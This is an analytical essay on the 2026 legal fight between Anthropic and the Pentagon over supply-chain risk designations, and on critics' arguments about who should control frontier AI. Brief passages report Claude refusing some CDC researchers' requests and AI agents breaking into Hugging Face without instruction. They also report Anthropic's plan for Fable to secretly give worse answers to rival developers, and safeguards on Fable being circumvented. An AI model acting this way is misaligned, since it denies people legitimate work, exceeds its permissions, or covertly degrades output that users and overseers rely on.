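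The formal paperwork followed on 3 March, under two laws. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." They did not reach a deal, and Anthropic sued on 9 March.

### The agreement OpenAI signed

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's order. The agreement allowed the Pentagon to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes" except for mass domestic surveillance and for directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy required human control.

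The exception for weapons is narrower than Anthropic's ban. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI argued that its contract referred to the laws and policies in force at the time, so the Pentagon could not widen its rights by rewriting its policy.

Critics thought the surveillance terms were too loose because they seemed to permit anything existing law allowed. OpenAI amended them within days. The new wording ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data from commercial brokers. Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Altman admitted that the company had rushed the announcement, which had looked opportunistic.

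OpenAI's agreement did have one advantage over Anthropic's. Its models would run only in the cloud, with OpenAI's safety filters in place and security-cleared staff involved. If this works as OpenAI describes, the company has some chance of noticing a forbidden use. Anthropic had a stricter rule but no way to see whether the Pentagon was breaking it. In a staff memo that leaked in March, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater". He later apologised for the memo's tone.

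Once OpenAI had agreed, the Pentagon needed Anthropic's consent less. Anthropic could refuse to supply its own model for autonomous weapons, but it could not stop the government from buying another company's model on easier terms.

### Three laws

The government threatened to use one law against Anthropic and used two others.

| Law | What it lets the government do | What the government must show | Outcome |
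|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Make a company accept defence orders and fill them first | That national defence needs the order | Threatened only |
| 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | Exclude a supplier from sensitive military computer systems | A risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system | Judge Lin overturned the designation on 27 August |
| 41 U.S.C. § 4713 | Exclude a supplier from an agency's contracts and subcontracts | A risk that "any person" will sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation on 25 September |

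Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the military could get supplies such as steel ahead of other customers. The Act might allow the Pentagon to demand a model that Anthropic already sells. It is much less clear that officials could use it to make Anthropic retrain Claude to do something it refuses to do, because they would be ordering a product that doesn't exist. Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Act, so the lawsuits did not settle this question.

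Section 3252 arose from a fear in 2010 that suppliers might hide malicious code in military equipment. Before using it, the secretary must consult officials, determine in writing that no less intrusive measure would work, and explain this to Congress. The Pentagon's rules also require a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. The law gives the secretary no power over what other agencies buy or over a contractor's unrelated business.

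Section 4713 comes from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, calls it rarely used and contrasts it with the ordinary purchasing channels the Pentagon could have used to end the relationship. An agency normally gives a company notice and a chance to respond before excluding it, but can act first in an urgent case. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) reports that challenges go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, and must be filed within 60 days. Anthropic therefore had to litigate in two courts at once.

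### Why Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March and issued a full ruling in August. She found that Anthropic did not fit the definition in section 3252, which concerns covert sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic had stated its conditions openly and offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The government's account of the danger also kept changing. Michael's first declaration to the court, on 17 March, warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence that it had no technical means of doing so, and the government did not rebut it. A week later Michael wrote only about the risk from future updates. But the Pentagon tests each new model before deciding whether to install it. Government lawyers eventually conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other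 "black box" AI model.

The Pentagon also skipped steps that the law requires. Its records contain no discussion of a less intrusive measure, such as ending the contract. The risk assessment should have come from the intelligence office, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating against Anthropic at the time. He completed the four-page memo one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

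Lin's most important finding was about free speech. The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from punishing people or companies for criticising it. To prove retaliation, a company must show that it engaged in protected speech, that the government took action likely to silence an ordinary person, and that the speech was a substantial reason for that action. The government can still win if it shows that it would have taken the same action without the speech.

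Trump and Hegseth had supplied much of the evidence. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", while Trump called its staff "Leftwing nut jobs". In his memo, Michael cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason the risk had grown.

Government lawyers answered that the Pentagon would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused in private, and would not have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish the company's speech. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from the negotiations, reasoning that if Michael had believed Anthropic might poison its software, he would hardly have told the company two days later that a deal was close. She decided that officials had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and might then have quietly signed a contract with it.

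She also found that the government had denied Anthropic a fair hearing, because the company learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Government lawyers did not defend Hegseth's order to contractors and admitted that no statute authorised it.

However, Lin rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. She also stressed that the Pentagon remained free to choose another supplier.

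### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the section 4713 designation in April. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, it saw a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Against that it weighed the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtained vital technology during a war. (The war with Iran had begun within days of the dispute.)

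In September two of the three judges, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao, upheld the designation. Section 4713 covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, "maliciously introduce unwanted function", extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" should imply malice, like the other items in the list, but the majority held that it did not. The text offers some support for each reading. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item, which favours the majority, but "otherwise" suggests that the items have something in common, which favours Anthropic.

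Under the majority's reading, the Pentagon needed only a reasonable belief that Claude might not do what it needed. At the hearing in May, Katsas had worried that the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. An analysis on Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and contractual restrictions can now count as manipulation if they might disrupt the government's work. The majority also excused the Pentagon's failure to give advance notice, because the company had a chance to respond afterwards and did not change the secretary's mind.

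The third judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. According to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), she thought that section 4713 required the same malicious intent as section 3252, and therefore that the Pentagon had used it unlawfully. At the hearing she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice.

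### The same events, read differently

The wording of the two statutes explains only part of the disagreement. The majority did not dispute Lin's view that section 3252 requires a bad motive, or that Anthropic had none. But both courts applied the same First Amendment to much the same record and reached opposite conclusions. Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for speaking. The majority found no causal link between the company's speech and its exclusion, and attributed the exclusion to Anthropic's refusal to accept a contract term.

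The majority and Lin also read two earlier incidents differently. In one, Claude refused some requests from researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2025. The majority took this as evidence that Claude might fail the military at a critical moment. Lin noted that the CDC had been using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

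The other incident concerned a military operation. According to Steptoe, the majority accepted that Anthropic had claimed a potential operation would breach its terms. In Lin's account, an unnamed executive asked a contractor about Claude's use, nobody tried to stop it, and Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection.

Lin's account of the motive is more convincing. The majority's account explains why the Pentagon would stop buying from Anthropic, but nobody said it had to keep buying. It explains less well why Hegseth tried to cut the company off from every business that worked with the military, or why officials wrote so much about its attitude. Still, the majority reviewed a narrower measure than Lin did, and judges have long been reluctant to overrule the military about its own equipment in wartime.

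Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) asks whether the majority's reasoning would also let the Pentagon designate a logistics company that refuses to send its staff into a war zone without protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute takes the government's side in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful military uses.

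On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal question of broad significance, as Foretek (2026) reported for Law360.

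Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) thought on 20 November that this one was likely, because the court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*).

The same day, Michael told CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply-chain risk. In the interview, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he complained that the company's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in Lin's account of the negotiations, so Michael was either describing Anthropic's ordinary terms or exaggerating.

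### Losing a customer

No rule gives a company the right to sell to the Pentagon, and Anthropic did not claim that right. It could afford to lose the $200 million agreement, which was worth little more than one day of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic was smaller in February, but the contract was a minor part of its business even then.

Hegseth's order to contractors was far more dangerous to Anthropic. Amazon and Google sell cloud services to the US military, and they have also invested in Anthropic and supply it with computing power. If they had obeyed the order literally, Anthropic might not have been able to run Claude. Anthropic told the court that the full set of measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone.

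Lin's temporary order came 27 days after the announcement. By then more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about the dispute, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had moved its work for a federal agency to a rival model. The government later argued that Anthropic's growth proved it had suffered no harm. Lin answered that the growth came after she had blocked the measures, so it showed little about what they would have done.

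The surviving designation is narrower. Mondaq explains that it applies to work on particular Pentagon contracts, and only once a contracting officer says so in writing. A company that builds military aircraft might have to stop using Claude to write their software, but its accountants could probably keep using it. According to Steptoe, in mid-October the Pentagon had still not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

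The courts therefore helped Anthropic most where the government had gone beyond choosing its own suppliers. They may help the next company less, because Section 3252 lets the Pentagon limit what it discloses about a designation, and when it does, the law bars some court challenges. Lawfare argued in Anthropic's case that there were several ways around this bar. The Pentagon put its whole record on the public docket this time, but an agency with more to hide might disclose less.

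### Keeping the product unchanged

Nobody has forced Anthropic to change Claude or drop its two bans. No court ordered this result, since the Defense Production Act never came before one. The Pentagon probably had less reason to use the Act once OpenAI agreed to supply a substitute.

That protection would disappear if Anthropic had the only model that could do the job. In April the company announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, and the government wanted access despite the dispute. Senior White House officials and Amodei discussed working together, and the press reported at the time that the National Security Agency was starting to use the model. Having the best model gives a developer more bargaining power, but it also gives the government a stronger reason to compel the developer.

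Anthropic's trust had no formal part in this. Amodei and his colleagues chose to refuse, and courts decided what the government could do in response. International rules did not help either, because both cases depended on US statutes and the Constitution.

The Pentagon and its cloud providers had tested each Claude model themselves, which helped persuade Lin that hidden sabotage was unlikely. The tests did not persuade the D.C. Circuit, whose majority was concerned about what Anthropic's training might lead Claude to refuse. An accurate test could confirm that concern, because Anthropic trains Claude to refuse some requests.

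Anthropic had broad public support in the D.C. Circuit, where former military leaders, 149 former judges, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting in a personal capacity filed briefs on its side. The docket lists one outside brief for the government, from Thayer. The majority still ruled for the government, although Lin had relied on similar briefs to show that the government's actions were scaring other companies and researchers into silence.

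Speaking out publicly also helped Anthropic in court. Without Amodei's essays, interviews and statement of 26 February, the company would have had little protected speech for the government to retaliate against, and Lin's constitutional ruling would have had a much weaker basis. On her reading, those statements also provoked the punishment. A developer that refused the same demand quietly might attract less anger, but it would have a weaker case if the government punished it anyway.

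## Are the critics right that these proposals rest on power they lack?

The critics are right about governments. No trustee or outside tester could have overruled the Pentagon in 2026, and no treaty covered its dispute with Anthropic. The most prominent critic also concluded that a developer must obey the state or expect the state to break it. That doesn't follow, and by late November Anthropic had kept its two bans and listed on the stock market. Some of the critics' alternatives would also restrain a government less than the proposals they are meant to replace.

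### Thompson's argument in five steps

Ben Thompson, who writes a newsletter on the business of technology, published Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* on 2 March 2026, three days after Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain risk designation. The United States had just begun bombing Iran, and Thompson took his starting point from the war. His argument has five steps:

1. A rule matters only if somebody can enforce it. Nobody stands above states to enforce international law, so the strongest state decides who is in the right.
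2. Some capabilities limit what even the strongest state can do. The United States can bomb Iran, but it can't safely bomb North Korea, which has nuclear weapons.
3. AI may become a capability of this kind. Amodei himself had compared selling advanced chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A company that controls such a capability and tells the military how to use it is building a power base independent of the state, which no state will tolerate.
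5. Anthropic must therefore accept a subordinate position and leave decisions about use to Congress and the president, or the government will destroy the company or remove Amodei.

Thompson's conclusion depends on where AI models are heading, since he accepts that current ones do not rival the US military. The first step of his argument applies to treaties. It also applies to trusts and outside testers, which he doesn't discuss, because neither can make a government comply.

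### Luckey's appeal to democracy

Thompson also quotes Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons maker Anduril, but says Luckey's argument is a different one. Luckey asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. He points out that somebody has to interpret even a reasonable-sounding limit. If a contract allows autonomous weapons only for defence, somebody must decide whether that covers an aircraft carrier off the coast of a country that regards its presence as an attack, and if the supplier decides, an executive is making military policy.

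Thompson's argument would apply equally well to a dictatorship, because it concerns what states do when something threatens their power. Luckey's argument depends on elections, so it gives a Chinese company no reason to obey Beijing. It also doesn't depend on AI being especially dangerous, since the same question arises with radar or satellites.

Luckey is right that vague limits give power to whoever interprets them. If the limits were in a statute, judges and legislators would interpret them instead of a supplier, though the words would be no clearer. But in March Congress had written no such statute. Gruber (2026), who read Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, observed that Congress was absent from the affair. Birchtree's *What are you going to do, stop me?* adds that the Pentagon was not carrying out any law on autonomous weapons or AI surveillance when it made its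 demands, so deferring to it meant deferring to the executive branch alone.

Voters may not want what Luckey wants on their behalf, either. In a YouGov poll for The Economist, almost twice as many Americans wanted AI companies to be able to limit what the military does with their products as wanted the military to decide for itself. A poll can't settle who has authority over the armed forces, but this one makes it harder to call a company's refusal undemocratic.

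### A prediction or a defence?

The journalist Nilay Patel called Thompson's essay a case for fascism. Thompson answered his critics the same day in an interview with the talk show TBPN. He said he had not meant to judge whether the government's conduct was good or bad, and he regretted not saying so in the essay. By "intolerable" he meant intolerable to people with power, not to himself. He thought the designation was probably too broad and that its purpose was to hurt Anthropic.

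Birchtree had already rejected this defence, arguing that an essay is giving advice if it presents submission and destruction as a company's only options and ends by telling the company to align itself with reality. That seems a fair reading of the text, whatever Thompson intended.

The prediction does give a company reason to prepare for retaliation, just as a shopkeeper who knows that a gang burns down shops may sensibly pay for protection. But the gang has no right to the money, and a neighbour who refuses to pay may still understand the danger. Anthropic's leaders may have understood what Hegseth could do and decided that the two bans were worth the risk.

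The prediction is also weaker than it looks, because a government that feared private companies with the power of a nuclear state would presumably act against all of them. This government punished only Anthropic, and on the same day it signed an agreement with OpenAI that also contained limits on surveillance and weapons. Judge Lin's finding that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic fits these facts better than a fear of rival powers does.

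Coercion also hurts the state. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, argues in Hyperdimensional's *Clawed* that the designation showed every investor that the government might try to ruin a company over a contract. He expected this to raise the cost of capital for the whole American AI industry and push foreign governments towards building their own models. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), adds that if AI becomes part of every product, companies forced to choose between their AI supplier and a small Pentagon contract may drop the Pentagon. A state that cared only about its own power would have to weigh these harms and might decide to leave the company alone.

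### Refusing to sell

Thompson's fourth step treats Anthropic's conditions as an attempt to control the US military. Ball replies that suppliers set conditions all the time. A satellite company may bar customers from using its service in certain countries, and the maker of a fighter jet may certify it only for certain conditions. The Trump administration reviewed Anthropic's terms in July 2025 and accepted them, so it can't have thought them outrageous.

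Ball concedes that Anthropic's terms felt to him more like an order to the customer ("you may not fly this jet above that altitude") than a statement about the product ("this jet is not certified above a certain altitude"). He thinks the military probably should not accept such terms and companies probably should not ask for them. The ban on autonomous weapons is a mixed case, because Amodei's main reason for it was that Claude was not reliable enough, which is a statement about the product. The surveillance ban is plainly a matter of policy.

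But a buyer that finds a contract term unacceptable should refuse to sign. Ball thinks the Pentagon should have cancelled the contract and said publicly why. If it worried that other contractors might build Claude into their own products, it could have advised them against accepting such terms or written a new clause into its purchasing rules. He compares what the Pentagon did instead to asking Google to sell it everyone's search records and threatening to blacklist the company if it refused.

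Patel would also have turned Anthropic down in Hegseth's place. He imagines Elon Musk offering the military his Starlink satellite service while reserving the right to cut it off during any war that Congress had not authorised. Many people would like that condition, but no army could rely on a service that its supplier might cut off during a war.

A company that declines to sell to an army leaves it as it was, but a company that can switch off a product in the middle of a battle has some control over the army. Anthropic could not switch off the models that the Pentagon had installed, and the Pentagon had another supplier within hours. The critics' point would be much stronger against a sole supplier that ran its model on its own computers.

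### Who commands the guns?

Parts of the U.S. government disagreed with one another in this dispute, though Thompson writes about it as a single actor. A district judge blocked the government's measures, and an appeals court upheld one of them. The National Security Agency was reportedly starting to use Anthropic's newest model while its parent department called the company a risk.

He told TBPN that force lies behind all of this. He said he pays his taxes because somebody with a gun would eventually come to his house if he didn't. That is true of taxpayers, but it doesn't explain why the person with the gun obeys a tax court. Judge Lin had no soldiers, yet officials complied with her order. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He gave them back after the Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no authority to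 seize them.

The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the 1740s that rulers are always outnumbered, so even a tyrant depends on the opinion of the people who carry out his orders. Thompson partly agrees, since he told TBPN that all laws depend on the consent of the governed. The governed include soldiers and civil servants, and if they think a court's order settles the matter, the court has the kind of power Thompson cares about.

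His own remedy depends on this. The essay calls for new laws and stronger oversight to limit state surveillance, and such laws can work only if one part of the state will enforce them against another. If the people with guns get their way, the new laws would be as empty as he thinks international law is.

Still, courts can restrain government pressure only if there is evidence of it. Patel lists ways for a president to put pressure on a developer without any formal designation. The federal government issues permits for power plants that data centres need, enforces competition law, and buys from the companies that supply Anthropic with chips and money. Officials could make dropping Anthropic an unspoken condition of those contracts, and Anthropic would struggle to prove it.

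Thompson's best evidence came three months after his essay. In June the government used its national security powers to forbid foreigners access to two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to the company's account, quoted in Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own staff, and the company had to shut both models off for every customer to comply. The government's letter gave no details, but Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. The company thought the danger was minor, but it complied before objecting.

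No trustee, tester or judge blocked the order, but it was only an export directive. It restricted who could use a product and didn't make Anthropic build anything. According to Stratechery's *Department of Defense/War*, a list of Thompson's articles on the subject, he thought the administration was very likely wrong about Fable but that Anthropic was ultimately responsible for dealing with the problem.

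### How good is the nuclear comparison?

Thompson took the third step of his argument from Amodei. In January Amodei was arguing against exporting chips to a rival state, and his comparison was about the danger of spreading a capability, not about who in the United States should command it. But he has made equally large claims elsewhere, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". Anthropic can't complain when officials believe what its chief executive says.

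Birchtree objects that all this is still a forecast, and that Thompson usually criticises people who want to regulate on the basis of forecasts. The objection is somewhat weaker now than it was in March, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did real damage without anyone telling them to. But those agents were far less powerful than an army, let alone a nuclear deterrent.

Patel has two better objections. The first is that a nuclear bomb does one thing, whereas AI does thousands of things across the economy, which makes it more like industrialisation. Factories eventually produced poison gas, bombers and the atomic bomb, and free societies regulated those weapons without letting the government take over any factory it wanted. The second is that the government has half a dozen suppliers to choose from, so it can hardly claim that it must override one company's property rights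 to get something that competitors will sell it.

Thompson himself pointed to two differences between AI and nuclear technology when he spoke to TBPN. Inspectors can track uranium and spot an enrichment plant, but software is much harder to track. The nuclear programme also began inside the government, which paid for all of it. AI companies spend far more than any government contract brings in, so they must sell to everybody to survive, and the government is a minor customer for a product it may one day need more than any other. Thompson compared this with the chipmaker Intel, whose co-founder Robert Noyce would sell chips to the government but would not design them for it, because he needed the largest possible market.

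The economist Noah Smith thinks Thompson's argument still holds despite all this. In Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, he argues that a state needs a monopoly on the use of force to make laws or protect anyone. Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If a company controlled a superintelligence, he argues, its chief executive would in effect rule the world, and if several companies did, they would rule it as warlords. He thinks Anthropic can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

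Smith's warlord argument answers Patel's point about rival suppliers, because competition between five private armies would reassure no one. But a state can have a monopoly on using force without having one on manufacturing. Private companies build America's fighter jets and tanks, and the state controls who may own them and where they may go. These companies can also decline a contract without threatening the state. Licensing of this kind is a third option between submission and revolt, and Smith's own headline suggests it.

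Applying the nuclear comparison only to the parts of AI it fits would be simplest, but those parts are hard to separate from the rest. Derek Thompson, another journalist, suggested in an interview with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark that AI resembles a factory that makes both spreadsheets and weapons, and that the comparison holds only for the weapons. Clark had described working with the government to remove the dangerous abilities from the product. But one model has both kinds of ability, and the safeguards that separate them can fail, as officials believed had happened with Fable.

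### Does safety serve the company?

Other critics think the talk of safety is marketing. Thompson, writing in Stratechery, sympathises with them but believes that people at Anthropic are sincere, and that their sincerity lets them do whatever suits the business with a clear conscience. He takes two examples from the launch of Fable.

Anthropic announced that it would record how customers used Fable and keep the records for 30 days, including for business customers it had promised to keep nothing on. It said it needed the records for safety, to catch people trying to get around the safeguards. Such records are also valuable for training better models. Anthropic promised not to use them that way, but Thompson noted that nothing would prevent it from changing its mind.

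The other example is more damaging. Anthropic planned to have Fable secretly give worse answers to anyone developing a rival frontier model. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and said it wanted to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. It later chose to pass such requests openly to an older model instead.

This happened a few months after the Pentagon accused Anthropic of being the kind of supplier that might secretly alter its product. Thompson thinks the plan proved the critics right, but it did so only in part, because it covered a model on Anthropic's own computers, not the copies inside the Pentagon. Still, Anthropic also supplies every later version the Pentagon installs, so this episode makes the government's worry about future updates, which looked weak to Judge Lin, more reasonable.

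Thompson goes too far when he infers that Anthropic thinks nobody else should build frontier models and that its leaders want power over everyone. The laws Amodei asked for in November would let officials block Anthropic's own training runs, and someone seeking unlimited power would be unlikely to ask for that. Anthropic's record of acting against its own interests is mixed, since it delayed its next model but had earlier withdrawn its promise to pause.

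The critics' charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Trustees choose directors, testers write reports and treaties set limits, but under all three proposals the companies still build and own the technology and decide how it behaves. Patel expects AI systems to do nearly all the work of the economy, the government and the army within 20 years. The companies write the documents that shape those systems' values, and he notes that they have little reason to draw attention to this. On Patel's podcast, Amodei answered that companies should write different documents and let users choose among them. That helps users who have a choice, but not someone being watched by police with a model the police chose.

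Ball opposes most heavy regulation, but he shares some of this concern. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that he worried about imbalances of power if AI companies came to be worth $50 trillion, roughly 25 times Anthropic's value when it listed. So a reader can think Anthropic was right to refuse the Pentagon without wanting the company to have the final say.

### What the critics would do instead

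Critics of private control have proposed several replacements. The table puts each of them to the four tests.

| Alternative | Whom it binds | What overseers can see | What it can stop | How hard it is to remove or ignore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laws limiting government use of AI | Agencies, whichever supplier they use | Whatever courts and Congress can get past official secrecy | A banned purchase or use | Congress must repeal it, but an agency may read it loosely in secret |
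| Supervision like that of banks | Developers | A company's systems and decisions | Training or a release, if the law allows | Officials can relax or misuse it |
| Public ownership | The developer | Everything, but only from inside the government | Any private use the government dislikes | The government polices itself |
| Open models | Nobody | The model, but not what people do with it | Nothing after release | Nobody can recall a copy |

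Only the laws in the first row apply to a government as a customer.

### Laws on surveillance and weapons

Nearly everyone in this argument wants such laws. Thompson told TBPN that he would like Anthropic to sell to the government and Congress to pass a law on digital surveillance. The old rules were written when an officer had to go somewhere and tap a telephone line, which limited how many people the state could watch. Computers removed much of that limit without any change in the law, and AI will remove more. Patel also wants laws against particular destructive uses and against an AI surveillance state.

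Anthropic's contract bound the Pentagon only when it used Claude, but a statute would also apply when it used AI from OpenAI or any other supplier, or software it wrote itself.

The law on purchased data has a specific gap. The Supreme Court held in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) that police generally need a warrant to obtain records of a phone's past movements from a phone company. In 2021 the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency told Congress that it did not think the ruling applied to location data bought from brokers. The proposed Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have closed this gap by stopping agencies from buying information that they would otherwise need a court order to get. The House of Representatives passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, but the Senate never voted on it, and it lapsed in January 2025.

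Congress has done even less about weapons. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, which members of both parties introduced in 2023, would have barred federal spending on any system that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. It lapsed without a vote in either house. The defence act passed in December 2024 requires the Pentagon to report on the autonomous weapons it approves, but doesn't limit those weapons. Any bill still pending when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse too.

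Ball is scornful about waiting for Congress. In Hyperdimensional he writes that passing a law is no longer anyone's first plan in America, because people who want quick results look for another instrument, even an unsuitable one. Anthropic's contract and the designation were both such instruments. Thompson accepts that new laws are hard to pass, but he thinks anyone who gives up on Congress should admit that the alternative is rule by an unelected executive.

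A president who wants the powers a bill would remove can veto it, and overriding the veto takes a two-thirds vote in both houses. Once the bill becomes law, though, a president can't repeal it alone.

Intelligence agencies can still interpret a law in secret. After 2001, Congress let the government collect business records that were "relevant" to a terrorism investigation. As Patel recounts, the National Security Agency used this power to collect the records of practically every American's phone calls, on the theory that some of them might matter, and a secret court approved. The public found out in 2013 only because a contractor, Edward Snowden, leaked the documents. The law did not bind the agency until after the leak, when an appeals court ruled in 2015 that the statute had never allowed the programme and Congress banned it.

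### Public ownership and closer control

Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, predicts that the public will demand nationalisation if Silicon Valley takes people's office jobs and also lets down the military. Noah Smith, who quotes Karp on his blog Noahpinion, thinks it is unreasonable to expect any state not to seek some control of frontier AI once it could become a weapon of mass destruction.

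Public ownership would solve Smith's problem with warlords but would not restrain an abusive government. If the Pentagon had owned Claude, nobody could have refused its demands. The government's record as an owner of nuclear technology is not reassuring either. From 1946 the Atomic Energy Commission both made America's nuclear weapons and oversaw nuclear safety. In the 1950s it assured people living near its Nevada test site that the fallout was harmless. Congress split the commission in 1974, partly because it could not both promote and regulate the same industry. In 1990 Congress apologised to the people who had lived downwind of the tests.

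Cost is another obstacle. Thompson told TBPN that government contracts for AI were worth single-digit billions of dollars, while the industry's spending on data centres was approaching a trillion a year. A government that took over a developer would have to fund that spending itself or keep selling to the public, and selling to the public would bring commercial pressures much like Anthropic's.

Ball would rather have regulators supervise AI companies as they do banks, by examining the whole company and not just each product. TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) reports his fear that state ownership would make other countries lose trust in American AI and could lead to tyranny. In an emergency, he would use the Defense Production Act to give the government priority access to computing power. That is close to what Congress wrote the Act for, and it would not require a company to change its model.

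Patel distrusts even supervision, because terms such as "catastrophic risk" and "threat to national security" are vague enough that an official could apply them to whatever the government dislikes. A regulator might label a model manipulative for criticising the president's tariffs, or dangerously autonomous for refusing to help with surveillance. He thinks Anthropic has been naive to ask for regulators to have such powers.

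This is a serious objection to Amodei's proposal that officials should be able to block a model, and the events of February strengthen it. It doesn't apply to every law. A rule that forbids an agency to buy location data, for example, gives officials no power over developers to abuse. Laws that let officials block a model need protections such as narrow definitions and quick access to a judge. Patel admits that some regulation is probably inevitable and that he doesn't know how to design it safely.

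### Models that anyone can run

Thompson's other remedy is open models, which developers publish for anyone to download and run. He argues in Stratechery that if all models stayed closed, their owners would have unimaginable power. He adds that other people will build powerful models whatever the careful companies do, and that the best defence against an AI is another AI.

Open models would weaken the companies' control over AI, which partly answers the charge of self-interest. A government also could not shut them off by sending a letter. But open models would free the government from its suppliers too. An agency that runs a downloaded model on its own computers does not have to negotiate terms with the developer, and the developer cannot see how the agency uses it.

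Patel estimates what it would cost to have AI watch every security camera in the United States. He assumes that there are 100 million cameras and that a model processes one frame from each every ten seconds, or about 3.15 million frames per camera per year. At 1,000 tokens (the units in which models process data) per frame and 10 cents per million tokens, this would cost about $315 a year per camera, or roughly $30 billion in total. He also assumes that the price of a given level of ability falls by 90% each year, which would reduce the total to about $300 million after two years.

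The estimate leaves out the cost of collecting and storing the video, and the government would need access to cameras that are mostly privately owned. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, two more years of falling prices would more than make up for it. Patel expects open models to be good enough for this work by 2028. Once they are, the surveillance could go ahead even if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all refused to take part.

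Open models also make Smith's other worry worse, that an angry teenager could trick an AI agent into designing a deadly virus and ordering it from a laboratory. The developer of a closed model can at least strengthen its safeguards or withdraw it, but anybody can remove the safeguards from an open model, and copies of it stay in circulation.

Thompson may be right that defenders with good AI would cope better than defenders without it. This is more plausible for software, where a defender can use a model to find and repair flaws before an attacker finds them, than for a virus, where the defender has to make a vaccine and get it to millions of people. It is least plausible for surveillance, because even if a citizen can download the same model as the government, only the government can demand the camera footage and arrest the people in it.
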